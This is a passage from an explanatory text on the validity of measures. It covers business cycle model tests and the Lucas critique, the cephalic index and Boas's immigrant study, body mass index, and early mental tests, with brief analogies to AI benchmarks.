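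The Adelmans then added random shocks to the model in two ways, which *Business Cycle Analysis of Econometric Model Simulations* (Zarnowitz, Boschan and colleagues, 1972) describes. In the first version, the Adelmans applied shocks only to the outside factors, and the model still did not produce realistic cycles. In the second, they applied shocks to the behavioural equations, so that consumers, for instance, spent a little more or less than their income implied. They based the typical size of each shock on how far the equation had missed the actual figures. This version produced cycles of three to four years that resembled those of the real economy on Burns and Mitchell's measures.

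Economists call this procedure the Adelman test. It involves computing the same measures for simulated and real data and checking whether anyone could tell the two apart. Klein and Goldberger had built their model for short-run prediction, so passing the test was an achievement. It was weaker evidence that random shocks cause real recessions because, as Zarnowitz and colleagues point out, that inference depends on how good the model is.

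Later models reproduced business cycles less well. Zarnowitz (1972), in *Econometric Model Simulations and the Cyclical Characteristics of the U.S. Economy*, studied four quarterly models. He started three of them just before actual turning points and gave them the true values of their external inputs. Over the next six quarters they reproduced between 60 and 90 per cent of the turns, depending on the model and the starting date, but the rises and falls were too small. The Bureau had classed series by whether they usually turn before, with or after the economy as a whole, and the simulated series showed this order only weakly. When Zarnowitz ran the models over their whole sample periods from a single starting point, output in two of them did not fall in either the 1957–58 or the 1960–61 recession. The models may have lacked the necessary shocks or their equations may have been wrong, and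 the simulations could not show which.

### A rival theory passes too

Thirty years after the Adelmans, King and Plosser repeated their test with a very different model in *Real Business Cycles and the Test of the Adelmans* (1989; journal version 1994). In a *real business cycle* model, fluctuations come from changes in productivity, and people respond as well as they can by changing how much they work, save and invest. King and Plosser's model had a single representative person producing a single good. Each quarter, productivity kept 95 per cent of its previous gap from trend, so periods of high or low productivity tended to last. On Burns and Mitchell's measures, the simulated cycles were again close to American ones.

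This was a problem because the two theories give opposite advice. In a model like Klein and Goldberger's, a government can often soften a recession by spending more. In a simple real business cycle model, people are already responding as well as they can to bad conditions, and a government that tries to prevent the fall in output makes them worse off. If both models pass the test, the result does not help anyone choose between them.

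Suppose an economist thinks the two theories equally likely, and each would produce the observed measures with probability 0.3. The measures give her no reason to change her mind, because the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. If the second theory would have produced them with probability 0.03, she should favour the first by ten to one. How well a theory fits matters less here than how much better it fits than its rivals. Likewise, if a language model could earn a benchmark score as easily by remembering leaked answers as by working the problems out, the score is no help in telling which it did.

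But King and Plosser's model may have passed because the test was too easy. Lücke (1997), in *Evaluation von Real-Business-Cycle Modellen mit Burns-Mitchell-Methodologie*, notes that they used no standard errors, so they had no way to say how large a mismatch had to be before it counted. He tried two similar models on West German data for 1960 to 1994. He simulated each 500 times and counted a measure as a failure if the real value lay more than two standard deviations from the simulated average. Some results for the first model, with all but the first row in per cent of the cycle average, were:

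| Measure | Real | Simulated average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a cycle, in months | 78 | 108 | 51 |
| Consumption: size of rise plus fall | 18.66 | 18.53 | 8.64 |
| Investment: size of rise plus fall | 38.74 | 40.40 | 11.42 |
| Consumption: monthly growth in contractions | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The first three rows look like successes, but the standard deviations are so wide that many other models would also have passed. The last row is a clear failure, because real consumption stagnated in contractions while the model's consumers smoothed their spending so well that it kept growing. Of 65 measures of size and growth, the first model failed 18 and the second failed 20, when chance alone would account for about three. King and Plosser had looked at the sizes of whole cycles, where the model's errors are hard to detect, and had left out the monthly growth rates. Lücke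 thinks that two of their five conformity indexes would also have failed with standard errors like his. Simkins found much the same with American data in *Do real business cycle models really exhibit business cycle behavior?* (1994): the broad features matched, but many of the magnitudes did not.

So Burns and Mitchell's measures could distinguish between theories, provided that economists used enough of them and allowed for chance. But more detailed measures will not always help. According to *Deconstructing the Success of Real Business Cycles* (2009), in models with the same basic structure, shocks to monetary policy, costs or consumers' preferences explain the usual data about as well as productivity shocks do. The fit comes mostly from that structure, so it is no evidence for productivity shocks in particular.

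### How the structural models did

Koopmans had promised that structural equations would make predictions more reliable. Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, tested whether seven models built from such equations met a minimum standard, forecasting better than a mechanical scheme containing no economics. A typical scheme is an *autoregression*, which predicts next quarter's investment, say, from investment in the last few quarters. Cooper fitted all the models to the same data and tested them on the same later period. He also supplied the true values of factors determined outside the models, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

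The mechanical schemes often predicted better than the econometric models. In *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, Nelson (1972) got much the same result for one of the largest models of the time. In earlier comparisons, Carl Christ found that naive rules beat the first versions of the Klein-Goldberger model, but Daniel Suits found that a later version beat the rules.

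These defeats don't show that economic knowledge is useless in forecasting. Economists who ran the models used their judgement to adjust the output before publishing it, and Cooper cites a study in which adjusted forecasts from the Wharton model beat those of leading business economists. *Has Macro Forecasting Failed?* (1992) reports that the average forecasts of survey participants were generally more accurate than naive and autoregressive extrapolations. Some recent structural models also forecast output better than autoregressions do, especially over longer horizons. Koopmans's argument didn't imply that a structural model must forecast better while conditions stay the same, but the defeats did remove the easiest evidence that the equations were right.

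The *Phillips curve* was a more direct test, because governments wanted to use it. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that over nearly a century British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Others drew similar curves for prices, and some thought a government could use them to choose lower unemployment in exchange for higher inflation. The 1960s seemed to bear this out in the United States. Between 1961 and 1969 unemployment fell from 6.7 to 3.5 per cent and inflation rose from 1.0 to 5.5 per cent. By 1975, however, unemployment was 8.5 per cent and inflation was 9.1 per cent. Higher oil prices explain part of this, but Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned in the late 1960s that the trade-off would disappear once people came to expect inflation. Glasner observes that Koopmans had explained in 1947, eleven years before Phillips published his curve, why such a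 curve could not guide policy.

Robert Lucas turned this warning into a general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). A small invented economy shows how it works. Suppose that unemployment is 6 per cent when inflation is what people expected, and half a point lower for each point of unexpected inflation:

Unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Firms hire more when prices rise unexpectedly, because they mistake the general rise for higher demand for their own goods. For years inflation varies unpredictably around 2 per cent, so people expect 2. An economist who doesn't observe expectations fits a line to the data and gets

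Unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

which is exactly right for every year on record. The government then decides to hold inflation at 6 per cent for good.

| Period | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Fitted line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, low year | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Old policy, middle year | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Old policy, high year | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| New policy, first year | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
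| New policy, later years | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

At first the policy works as predicted. Then people learn to expect 6 per cent inflation, and unemployment goes back to 6 per cent. Only 6 of the 7 in the fitted line was a fixed feature of behaviour. The other 1 came from people expecting 2 per cent inflation, and the new policy changed that expectation.

Lucas criticised the structural models. Koopmans had assumed a persistent relation between people's information and their decisions. Lucas argued that this relation depends on how people forecast, which in turn depends on what the government usually does. Many equations that economists had called structural were therefore the kind of untraced regularity that Koopmans had criticised. How much this matters in practice varies, because a small policy change that nobody notices would leave the estimated relation unchanged. The critique shows only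 that economists can't tell from a good fit under the old policy whether a relation will hold under a new one.

Christopher Sims attacked a different part of the programme in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980). To identify an equation, economists had to assume that certain variables did not belong in it, and large models needed many such assumptions. Sims called them "incredible" because model builders had often made them for convenience, without a good economic reason. Expectations made these assumptions even harder to defend, including in Koopmans's rainfall example. If buyers can store the crop and follow the weather, a drought will lead them to expect higher prices and buy at once, so rainfall shifts demand as well as supply.

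Sims proposed *vector autoregressions*, in which past values of every variable help to predict every other. His had six variables: money, output, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices. Economists still use such systems widely, and forecasting with them takes little theory. But when money and output move in the same quarter, the equations alone do not show which moved the other. Sims had greatly reduced the number of assumptions, but identifying the effect of a change in money still requires an assumption, such as that output responds only after a quarter.

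### Reporting the facts again

In *Business Cycles: Real Facts and a Monetary Myth* (1990), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who had developed the first real business cycle models, complained that reporting business cycle facts had been taboo among economists ever since Koopmans's review. They fully accepted his first criticism, that theory must guide the choice of what to report. But they rejected his demand for a probability model of how chance affects each variable, because facts reported without one can still show where a theory is wrong.

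They took their variables from growth theory: output, consumption, investment, hours worked, capital and productivity, together with prices and money. They drew a smooth trend through each series, treated deviations from the trend as the cycle, and reported how large the deviations were and how closely they moved with output. They found that since the Korean War, American prices had tended to be below trend when output was above it. Many economists had assumed that the two rose together and had built theories to explain why.

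The facts were useful, but they depended on theory, because choosing a trend means making an assumption about how economies grow, and different trends can give different facts. Kydland and Prescott's trends removed the growth within cycles that Burns and Mitchell had kept. In 1995 Timothy Cogley and James Nason showed that Kydland and Prescott's method can create apparent cycles in a series that wanders at random.

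### Dating and forecasting recessions now

Since 1978 a committee of economists at the Bureau has dated American recessions. It looks for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee consults monthly figures for income, employment, consumer spending, sales and industrial production, and in recent decades has given most weight to employment and to income excluding government transfers. It has no fixed formula. A very deep decline can qualify even if it is short, so the committee counted the two months after February 2020 as a recession.

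The Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research accepts delay in order to be accurate. In December 2008 it announced that a recession had begun a year earlier. In 2022 early estimates showed output falling for two quarters in a row, which newspapers often treat as the definition of a recession, but employers were adding jobs quickly and the committee did not declare one. Revised figures later showed that output had risen slightly in the second quarter of that year.

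A mechanical rule would be easier to repeat, but it involves choices too. Lücke dated West German cycles from output alone, using a computer program developed by the Bureau, and found an expansion of only nine months in 1981. Other researchers don't count it, but leaving it out would have meant a contraction of almost three years. Dating cycles requires a definition of a recession and some view of which series matter, but not an explanation of why recessions happen. Economists with incompatible explanations use the same dates.

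Forecasting from indicators also goes back to Burns and Mitchell, who in 1938 published a list of 21 series that had been reliable signs of recovery. The Conference Board, an American business research group, now combines ten series into a leading economic index. The ten include working hours and new orders in manufacturing, building permits, share prices and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The index has usually fallen before a recession, though its lead has varied from a few months to more than a year.

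Part of this record comes from hindsight, because the index's compilers have changed its components after seeing which ones failed. In 1991 Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested an earlier version using only the figures available at each date, and found that it forecast industrial production much worse than the revised index seemed to.

The index then fell almost continuously from spring 2022 to the start of 2024, and the Conference Board repeatedly forecast a recession until it withdrew the signal in February 2024. No recession came, and output grew by nearly 3 per cent in 2023. One plausible reason for the false alarm is that four of the ten series concern manufacturing. After the pandemic people moved their spending from goods back to services, so factories slowed while the rest of the economy grew. Koopmans had this kind of failure in mind, since the link between factory orders and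 total output depended on a mixture of spending that had changed. But forecasters who knew more theory also expected a recession. Economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2022 put the chance of one within a year at 63 per cent on average.

### Predicting what a policy will do

Koopmans's case has held up best here, though economists now often manage with less theory than he expected. In *Monetary Policy Surprises, Credit Costs, and Economic Activity* (2015), Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi studied how a rise in interest rates affects output. Central banks tend to raise rates when the economy is strong, so a plain correlation would mix the effect of the rise with its cause. Gertler and Karadi therefore measured policy surprises by how far financial market prices moved in the half hour around each Federal Reserve announcement. They used these surprises much as Koopmans used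 rainfall, combining them with a vector autoregression rather than a complete model of the economy.

They had to assume that the announcement affected markets only through interest rates. Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson found in 2018 that forecasters became more optimistic about growth after an unexpected rise in rates, apparently because they thought the Federal Reserve had seen good news. If so, the surprises reflect news about the economy as well as policy, and the estimates need correcting. Even a corrected estimate would describe the effects of surprises from a central bank whose usual behaviour people already know. If the bank adopted a new rule for setting rates, people would form their expectations differently, and an economist would need a theory of how expectations form.

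## Two indices of body shape: the cephalic index and the body mass index

Two careful people who measure the same head will usually agree to within a millimetre or two. Yet for decades anthropologists used head measurements, especially the *cephalic index* (the breadth of the head as a percentage of its length), to support a claim about race that turned out to be false. The *body mass index*, which is weight divided by the square of height, is just as easy to calculate. It too is unreliable for its usual purpose, judging how fat a particular person is, but it predicts illness in large groups, and doctors and statisticians still use it.

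### Breadth over length

The Swedish anatomist Anders Retzius devised the cephalic index in the 1840s. It is 100 times the head's greatest breadth divided by its greatest length from front to back. By convention, people with an index below about 75 are called long-headed, and those above about 80 are called round-headed. According to NZ Skeptics' *The Cephalic Index* (2022), Retzius believed that the human races had separate origins and used the index to tell them apart.

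A head 150 mm broad and 180 mm long has a cephalic index of 83.3. So does a head 125 mm broad and 150 mm long, although it is a sixth smaller in both dimensions. The index therefore doesn't measure head size, which other researchers were treating as a sign of intelligence.

The cephalic index was popular partly because anyone with a pair of callipers could measure it. A contributor to NZ Skeptics once measured an evening class as the students came in, finishing before the lecture began. The index worked on skulls as well as on living people, so researchers could compare army recruits with bones from an ancient grave. Anthropologists also thought it met the conditions for a marker of race. *Heredity, Environment, and Cranial Form* (Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard, 2003) explains that such a marker had to be inherited and unaffected by surroundings or customs. If head shape met these conditions,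 researchers could use the index to identify a few fixed racial types that had lasted since the start of the present geological period.

Like a reliable test, the cephalic index was fairly *precise*. On the larger head above, a 1 mm measurement error changes it by only about half a point. This precision shows only that people can measure heads well. It has no bearing on whether head shape identifies a race, so it doesn't make the index *valid*.

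There were early signs that it did not. Retzius classed Celts, Germans and Scandinavians as long-headed, and Slavs, Finns and Mongols as round-headed. But Greenlanders, Africans and several native American peoples were long-headed too, so he added a second distinction based on the face. Later measurements showed that the Nuer of South Sudan were the most long-headed people in the world. Believers in European superiority replied that European heads were long at the front, where they located the higher faculties, and African heads at the back. The index could not support this reply, because it does not distinguish length at the front from length at the back. Those who made it had ranked the races beforehand and changed their reading of the numbers to fit.

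### Boas's immigrants

Franz Boas, an anthropologist at Columbia University, had doubted the value of the cephalic index since at least 1899, when he wrote that measurements "should always have a biological significance". In 1908 the United States Immigration Commission, which was investigating immigration for Congress, gave him a chance to test it. He had hoped to measure 120,000 people, but by 1910 he and 13 assistants had measured 17,821 immigrants and children of immigrants in New York City. They came from seven groups: East European Jews, Bohemians, Sicilians, Neapolitans, Poles, Scots, and Hungarians and Slovaks, whom he counted as one group. About 40 per cent were born in the United States.

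Boas mainly compared children of the same group and age, some born in Europe and some in America. If the index marked a fixed type, their birthplace should have made no difference. Jews born in eastern Europe had an index of about 83, and those born in America about 81. Among Sicilians, the index was about 78 for those born in Europe and more than 80 for those born in America. Boas published his results between 1910 and 1912, most fully in the Immigration Commission's *Changes in Bodily Form of Descendants of Immigrants* (1911).

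Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard later recalculated the averages for 7,602 children of immigrants aged 25 or under. They adjusted for age and sex, so their figures differ a little from Boas's, and they list his Neapolitans as Central Italians.

| Group | Born in Europe | Born in the US | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohemians | 85.92 | 84.97 | −0.95 |
| Hungarians and Slovaks | 85.35 | 84.78 | −0.57 |
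| East European Jews | 84.61 | 82.94 | −1.67 |
| Poles | 84.42 | 84.32 | −0.10 |
| Central Italians | 82.06 | 82.96 | +0.90 |
| Scots | 79.45 | 78.36 | −1.09 |
| Sicilians | 78.95 | 80.31 | +1.36 |

The differences among Bohemians, Jews, Central Italians and Sicilians are very unlikely to be due to chance. The other three samples were too small to determine whether the same is true of them.

The differences between supposed races were not much larger than these changes of one or two points. Jews and Sicilians born in Europe were 5.7 points apart, while those born in America were 2.6 points apart. The gap between Jews and Central Italians shrank from 2.6 points to almost zero. An anthropologist who sorted the American-born children by head shape would have put these last two groups together, although their parents' groups were clearly different. Anthropologists had trusted the index because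 they thought it stayed the same for thousands of years, but it had changed within one generation.

Boas anticipated one alternative explanation, that earlier immigrants had differed from later ones. The mother of an American-born boy of 15 must have arrived more than 15 years before, while a foreign-born boy of the same age had come more recently. Boas therefore compared children with their own parents, and found that the American-born differed from their parents more than the foreign-born did. He also compared American-born and foreign-born people whose families had left Europe in the same year, and the difference remained.

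Another explanation was a change in infant care. In eastern Europe, Jewish and Bohemian mothers wrapped their babies tightly and laid them on their backs, which might have flattened the skull and so raised the index. In New York, Jewish families dropped the custom and Bohemian families gradually gave it up. But Italian families kept wrapping their babies for years after they arrived, and the heads of Sicilian children changed anyway.

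Boas was less careful in his inferences. Since even the most stable features of the body had changed, he wrote, "the whole bodily and mental make-up of the immigrants may change". He had measured heads, faces, height and hair colour, but no mental traits. He did acknowledge that the study covered only one kind of American environment and a few European peoples, and that some of the samples were small.

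The Commission dismissed Boas's conclusions, and critics attributed his results to careless measuring or a high rate of illegitimacy among immigrants. In 1928 he replied by publishing 504 pages of his raw data.

### Two teams, one set of figures

More than seventy years later, two teams separately entered those pages into a computer. Corey Sparks and Richard Jantz concluded in *A Reassessment of Human Cranial Plasticity* (2002) that Boas was wrong, but a few months later Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard concluded that he was mostly right.

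The teams had mostly asked different questions. Sparks and Jantz asked whether ancestry or birthplace explained more of the variation in head shape. They expected birthplace to explain most of it if Boas was right, but found that ancestry explained far more. They also estimated *heritability*, the share of the variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences, at 0.55 for head length and 0.61 for head breadth.

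These results do not contradict Boas, as an invented example shows. Suppose three immigrant couples have average indices of 80, 84 and 88, and their American-born children score 78, 82 and 86. The differences among the children come entirely from their families, so heritability is as high as it can be. Yet each child's index is two points below the parents' average. Heritability describes what makes people in one population differ from one another, so a change that affects all of them equally does not alter it.

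Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard made this argument in *Boas's Changes in Bodily Form* (2003). They added that Boas had never called head shape mainly a product of environment. In *The Mind of Primitive Man* he described differences in head development as primarily hereditary, and he expected any changes to be strictly limited.

Part of Sparks and Jantz's own evidence supports Boas. They compared American-born and foreign-born children of the same age and group in 156 separate tests, some on the cephalic index and others on the raw measurements. They counted a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than once in a thousand times. They found 11 such differences in the index, whereas chance alone would be expected to produce about 0.2 even if all 156 tests had been on the index.

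The reanalyses weakened one of Boas's arguments. He had reported that head shape changed more the longer a mother had lived in America before the birth, and historians had treated this as his best evidence that the environment was responsible. Sparks and Jantz did not test this directly, because they counted the years each child had spent in America. Gravlee and colleagues used the mother's years, as Boas had, and found that this measure explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in any group. They relied more on the resemblance between parents and children. The correlation between a child's index and the average of the parents' was 0.643 for children born in Europe and 0.431 for those born in America.

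Both analyses therefore support the findings that head shape differs more between groups than between birthplaces and that it changes slightly when families move. Jantz himself accepted in *The Meaning and Consequences of Morphological Variation* (2004) that small changes had occurred, but he considered any further conclusion premature.

The cause is still uncertain. Jantz thought that infant care might explain more of the change among Jews than Boas had allowed, because the American-born and foreign-born already differed markedly at ages one and two, when wrapping would have the strongest effect. For Sicilians, Jantz suggested poverty, because poorly nourished children may grow shorter heads. Southern Italian immigrants earned $9.61 a week in 1909, compared with $13.15 for Jewish immigrants. Jantz and Logan (2010), in *Why does head form change in children of immigrants?*, used Boas's data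 to test both ideas. Another possibility is that immigrants married outside their home villages, which would have changed the mixture of genes even though Boas had left out marriages between nationalities.

Under any of these explanations, the index fails as a marker of race. If wrapping a baby, feeding it badly or marrying outside the local area can change the index, it does not identify a permanent type. Boas could refute the claim of fixed types without explaining the change, because a single wrong prediction was enough. The precision of the index helped him, since sloppy measurements could easily have hidden such a small change.

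The index also made it harder to find the cause, because it combines two measurements that can change separately. Compared with foreign-born boys of the same age, American-born Jewish boys had heads 2.2 mm longer and 1.8 mm narrower, while American-born Sicilian boys had heads 2.4 mm shorter and only 0.7 mm wider. By Jantz's calculation, length accounted for 97 per cent of the difference among Sicilians but only 44 per cent among Jews. Someone who saw only the index would think the same thing had happened to both groups in opposite directions.

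Most anthropologists gave up classifying races by the index, but Nagar, Singi and colleagues (2024), in *Cephalic Index Variation in the Indigenous Population of Tribal Districts*, still call it the most commonly used index for determining race. They measured 413 people in the Indian Himalayas and found averages of 78.90 for men and 79.81 for women. Boas's European-born Sicilians and Scots, at 78.95 and 79.45, fall between the two.

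### Weight over height squared

The body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. It goes back to the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who in the 1830s was trying to describe the average man and had no particular interest in obesity. He noticed that among adults, weight rises roughly with the square of height.

Taller adults tend to be slimmer in proportion, so under Quetelet's rule weight rises with the square of height. If tall people were enlarged copies of short people, it would rise with the cube. Someone 1.60 m tall who weighs 60 kg has a BMI of 23.4. Under Quetelet's rule, the corresponding person at 1.80 m weighs 76 kg and has the same BMI. An exact enlargement to 1.80 m would weigh 85 kg and have a BMI of 26.4, so if people scaled that way, the index would make tall people look fatter than they are.

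Ancel Keys, an American physiologist, and colleagues gave the body mass index (BMI) its present name in *Indices of Relative Weight and Obesity* (1972). Using data from 7,424 healthy men in five countries, they compared it with several other indices, including weight divided by height and the ponderal index, which uses the cube root of weight. They estimated the men's body fat from skinfold thickness and, in some smaller groups, from body density, since fat is less dense than muscle. They wanted an index that rose with fatness and had little to do with height. The ponderal index did worst by these standards, and BMI did slightly better than weight divided by height. BMI also needed no table of average weights, which would differ between countries and decades.

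Keys and colleagues could measure fat in other ways, and they chose BMI because it matched those measurements better than rival indices did. This showed only that BMI was the best of a few simple formulas, not how often it would be wrong about one person. Nobody could check the cephalic index this way, because nobody had an independent measure of racial type.

BMI can be a badly wrong guide to how much fat a person carries. Take two men who are both 1.80 m tall and weigh 95 kg. One lifts weights and has 11 kg of fat, while the other works at a desk and has 30 kg. Both have a BMI of 29.3, just below 30, the usual threshold for obesity. The formula uses total weight, so it cannot distinguish fat from muscle, or fat around the organs from fat on the hips.

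BMI has a better record as a predictor. In 2009 the Prospective Studies Collaboration pooled 57 studies that recorded the BMI of almost 900,000 adults and counted deaths over the following years. Death rates were lowest at a BMI between about 22.5 and 25. Above that range, each additional five points was associated with a death rate about 30 per cent higher. Rates also rose below it, partly because of diseases linked to smoking, so the pattern doesn't show that weight itself causes every difference.

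Such a forecast is much more useful to a government than to a patient. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people with a BMI of 25 die in a given year. At a BMI of 30 the figure would be about 13. In a city with a million people at a BMI of 30, this means about 3,000 extra deaths, which a health department would want to plan for. But a doctor who sees one patient with a BMI of 30 knows only that the chance of surviving the year is about 98.7 per cent instead of 99, and still has to find out whether the patient is ill. *Clinical evaluation and treatment of obesity in women across selected life stages* gives the examples of a patient with a BMI of 37 and no complications, and another with a BMI of 28 and severe metabolic disease.

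The forecast also varies between populations. According to *Beyond BMI*, people in some ethnic groups, including Asian Americans, develop high blood pressure and diabetes at a lower BMI than others. Korean doctors diagnose obesity at a BMI of 25 or above, so both men in the example would count as obese in Seoul but only as overweight in London.

### The 2025 commission

In January 2025 a commission organised by *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology*, a medical journal, proposed a new way to diagnose obesity. I.M. Matters (2025), a publication of the American College of Physicians, reports that at least 90 per cent of the experts agreed on each recommendation and that 76 organisations endorsed the result. The commission decided that BMI should serve only as a stand-in for health risk in whole populations, in research or in screening, and should not be used on its own to measure an individual's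 health.

The commission separated the question of whether a person has too much fat from whether the fat has made the person ill, which diagnosis based on BMI had treated as one question. *The impact of the Lancet Commission definition of obesity on its prevalence* lists three ways to establish excess fat. A doctor can measure it directly, for instance with an X-ray scan, or confirm a high BMI with one other body measurement, such as waist circumference or waist-to-height ratio. Two such measurements are also enough, whatever the BMI. Above a BMI of 40, doctors may assume excess fat without checking.

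Suppose the weightlifter has a waist of 84 cm and the office worker one of 108 cm. Common limits for European men are 102 cm for the waist and 0.5 for the ratio of waist to height. The weightlifter is below both limits, with a ratio of 0.47, while the office worker is above both, with a ratio of 0.60, so the office worker has excess fat even though his BMI is below 30. If his organs work normally and he can manage everyday activities, he has what the commission calls *preclinical obesity*, a raised risk of later disease. If the fat has already damaged his heart, for example, or made it hard for him to walk, he has *clinical obesity*, which the commission treats as an illness.

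The Royal College of Physicians, a British professional body, welcomed the change, and its adviser on obesity said that relying on BMI had "often misrepresented the condition". But a later study, *Preclinical and clinical obesity*, suggests that one of the new checks adds little. It applied the criteria to a representative survey of American adults and to a large German study. Almost everyone whose BMI was in the obese range also exceeded the limit on at least one other body measurement. So muscular people whom BMI wrongly labels obese are rare in the general population.

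This result is weaker evidence for BMI than it looks. A large waist and a high BMI often go together, and waist measurements are imperfect guides to where fat lies, so their agreement doesn't show that either measures fat well. The result also covers only people above the threshold. The office worker is below it, so a doctor who measured waists only at a BMI of 30 or more would miss him. A second measurement of shape also can't replace an examination for organ damage.

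Practice has changed less than the commission hoped. *An overview of obesity‐related complications*, written after the proposal, notes that treatment guidelines still define obesity by BMI alone, with a threshold of 30 for most people and 25 for Asian people.

### Why BMI survived

Both indices are precise, but neither is a valid measure of what people most wanted to know about an individual. BMI, however, was useful for something else. Anthropologists valued the cephalic index because it was supposed to reveal a person's racial type, so it had little use in the study of race once the idea of fixed types failed. It remains a convenient description of head shape, and doctors use it to describe unusual skulls in infants.

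Doctors could stop treating BMI as a measure of one person's fat and still use it to forecast deaths in a population. That forecast doesn't require a full theory of how fat causes disease, but researchers have to check it in each population, as the lower BMI thresholds for Asian populations show. They may have to check it again if people's bodies change, for example if a less active generation has more fat and less muscle at the same weight.

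If a company's reasoning benchmark turns out not to measure reasoning, the company could similarly claim that the score still predicts how well a model will do some job. To support that claim, it would need evidence like the 57 BMI studies, in which researchers recorded BMI first and counted the outcomes afterwards.

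## Bodily tests of intelligence and criminality

From the 1870s, researchers also took bodily measurements to assess people's ability and inclination to crime. Some treated reaction times, grip strength and head size as signs of intelligence, while others looked for physical marks of a born criminal. Neither group had much success. In 1905, two French psychologists published an intelligence test that did work. It had little settled theory behind it, but they had checked it against something outside the laboratory.

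### Galton and Cattell

Francis Galton, an English scientist who studied heredity, opened a laboratory at the International Health Exhibition in London in 1884. Visitors paid threepence, and Galton took measurements including their height, weight, grip strength, eyesight, hearing and punching speed. More than 9,000 people took part. Galton reasoned that we learn about the world only through our senses, so people with sharper senses have more information to reason with.

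The American psychologist James McKeen Cattell turned this into a programme and coined the term "mental test". His *Mental Tests and Measurements* (1890) proposed ten tests, which together took about an hour. He measured how hard people could squeeze, how fast they could move a hand through 50 cm, how far apart two points on the skin had to be to feel separate, and how much pressure on the forehead hurt. People also compared weights, reacted to a sound, named colours, divided a line in half, judged an interval of ten seconds and repeated letters they had just heard.

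Cattell had little theory behind his tests. He defended the squeeze of the hand as a mental test by arguing that nobody can separate bodily from mental energy. He admitted that no one could foresee what inferences the results of the test with two points on the skin would support. He hoped that large numbers of results would show how mental processes depend on one another, and that they might help people choose their training or help detect disease.

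The first of the remarks Galton added to the article was an objection. Cattell had not proposed checking the measurements against an independent estimate of each person's powers, and Galton wanted researchers to do so to learn which measurements were worth taking. Even a few words from somebody who knew the person well would do, such as "mobile, eager, energetic".

### Wissler's correlations

Cattell moved to Columbia University in New York and tested its first-year students every year. His student Clark Wissler eventually compared the test results of about 250 freshmen with an outside standard, their college marks, in *The Correlation of Mental and Physical Tests* (1901). Each student had spent about 45 minutes on an expanded set of tests. One test was to cross out every A on a sheet of 500 capital letters as fast as possible.

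| Measures compared | Students | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time and crossing out As | 252 | −0.05 |
| Naming colours and crossing out As | 159 | 0.21 |
| Reaction time and average mark | 227 | −0.02 |
| Strength of hand and average mark | 204 | −0.08 |
| Memory for a passage and average mark | 86 | 0.19 |
| Latin and mathematics marks | 228 | 0.58 |
| Latin and Greek marks | 121 | 0.75 |
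| Gymnasium mark and average mark | 119 | 0.53 |

Three of these tests were supposed to measure quickness, but a student who reacted quickly to a sound was no more likely than anyone else to be quick at finding letters. The tests also had almost no correlation with college marks, even when Wissler averaged the test results. Marks in different courses, however, correlated fairly well with each other. Diligence as well as ability may explain this, since the gymnasium mark depended mainly on attendance and still correlated 0.53 with the rest.

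Wissler wrote that the results "lead us to doubt the existence of such a thing as general ability". He did not claim to have settled the matter, and he wanted psychologists to keep testing. But according to the encyclopedia article *Cattell, James McKeen*, psychologists soon abandoned Cattell's tests because the tests had produced nothing useful. Columbia kept testing its freshmen for some years.

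### What a correlation near zero can hide

Later psychologists objected that Wissler's students were too alike and his measurements too unreliable. Both problems shrink correlations. All the students had passed Columbia's entrance examinations, so few were of low ability. Wissler also had only three to five reaction times for each student, and the first and fifth correlated at just 0.31.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that quick reactions correlate 0.30 with intelligence in the whole population, and that Columbia students vary half as much in intelligence as people in general. Among the students, the correlation falls to about 0.16. If single reactions correlate 0.31 with one another, the average of five has a reliability of 5 × 0.31 / (1 + 4 × 0.31), or 0.69, which lowers the correlation to 0.16 × √0.69, or 0.13. If marks correlate 0.6 with intelligence,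 the correlation between quick reactions and marks is only about 0.08. In a sample of 227 students, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.07, so Wissler could easily have found no correlation.

Unreliability is a less convincing explanation for the low correlations of some of the other tests. Wissler had results for 35 students who repeated the test of crossing out the letter A as seniors, and 25 of them ranked in the same quarter as four years before. The test evidently measured something stable about them, yet it correlated only −0.09 with marks. The similarity of the students probably explains more of the low correlations. Likewise, if researchers compare only the strongest language models, two benchmarks may hardly correlate even though they draw on the same ability.

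Modern studies have found the relation Cattell was looking for. In 2001 Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford reported on 900 Scots in their mid-fifties who had not been selected for ability. Scores on an intelligence test correlated −0.31 with the time people took to press a key when a signal appeared, so quicker people tended to score higher. When people had to choose among four keys, the correlation was −0.49.

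These figures support a link between quickness and intelligence, but the link is too weak to have made the tests a good way of judging individuals. Wissler explained correlations by how much one measurement narrows the likely range of another. Height and weight correlated 0.66 in his sample, so students of the same weight varied about three quarters as much in height as students in general. By the same calculation, people with the same simple reaction time still vary about 95 per cent as much in intelligence as people in general. Spearman drew a different lesson from weak correlations like Wissler's, and proposed his general factor in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904).

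### Head size

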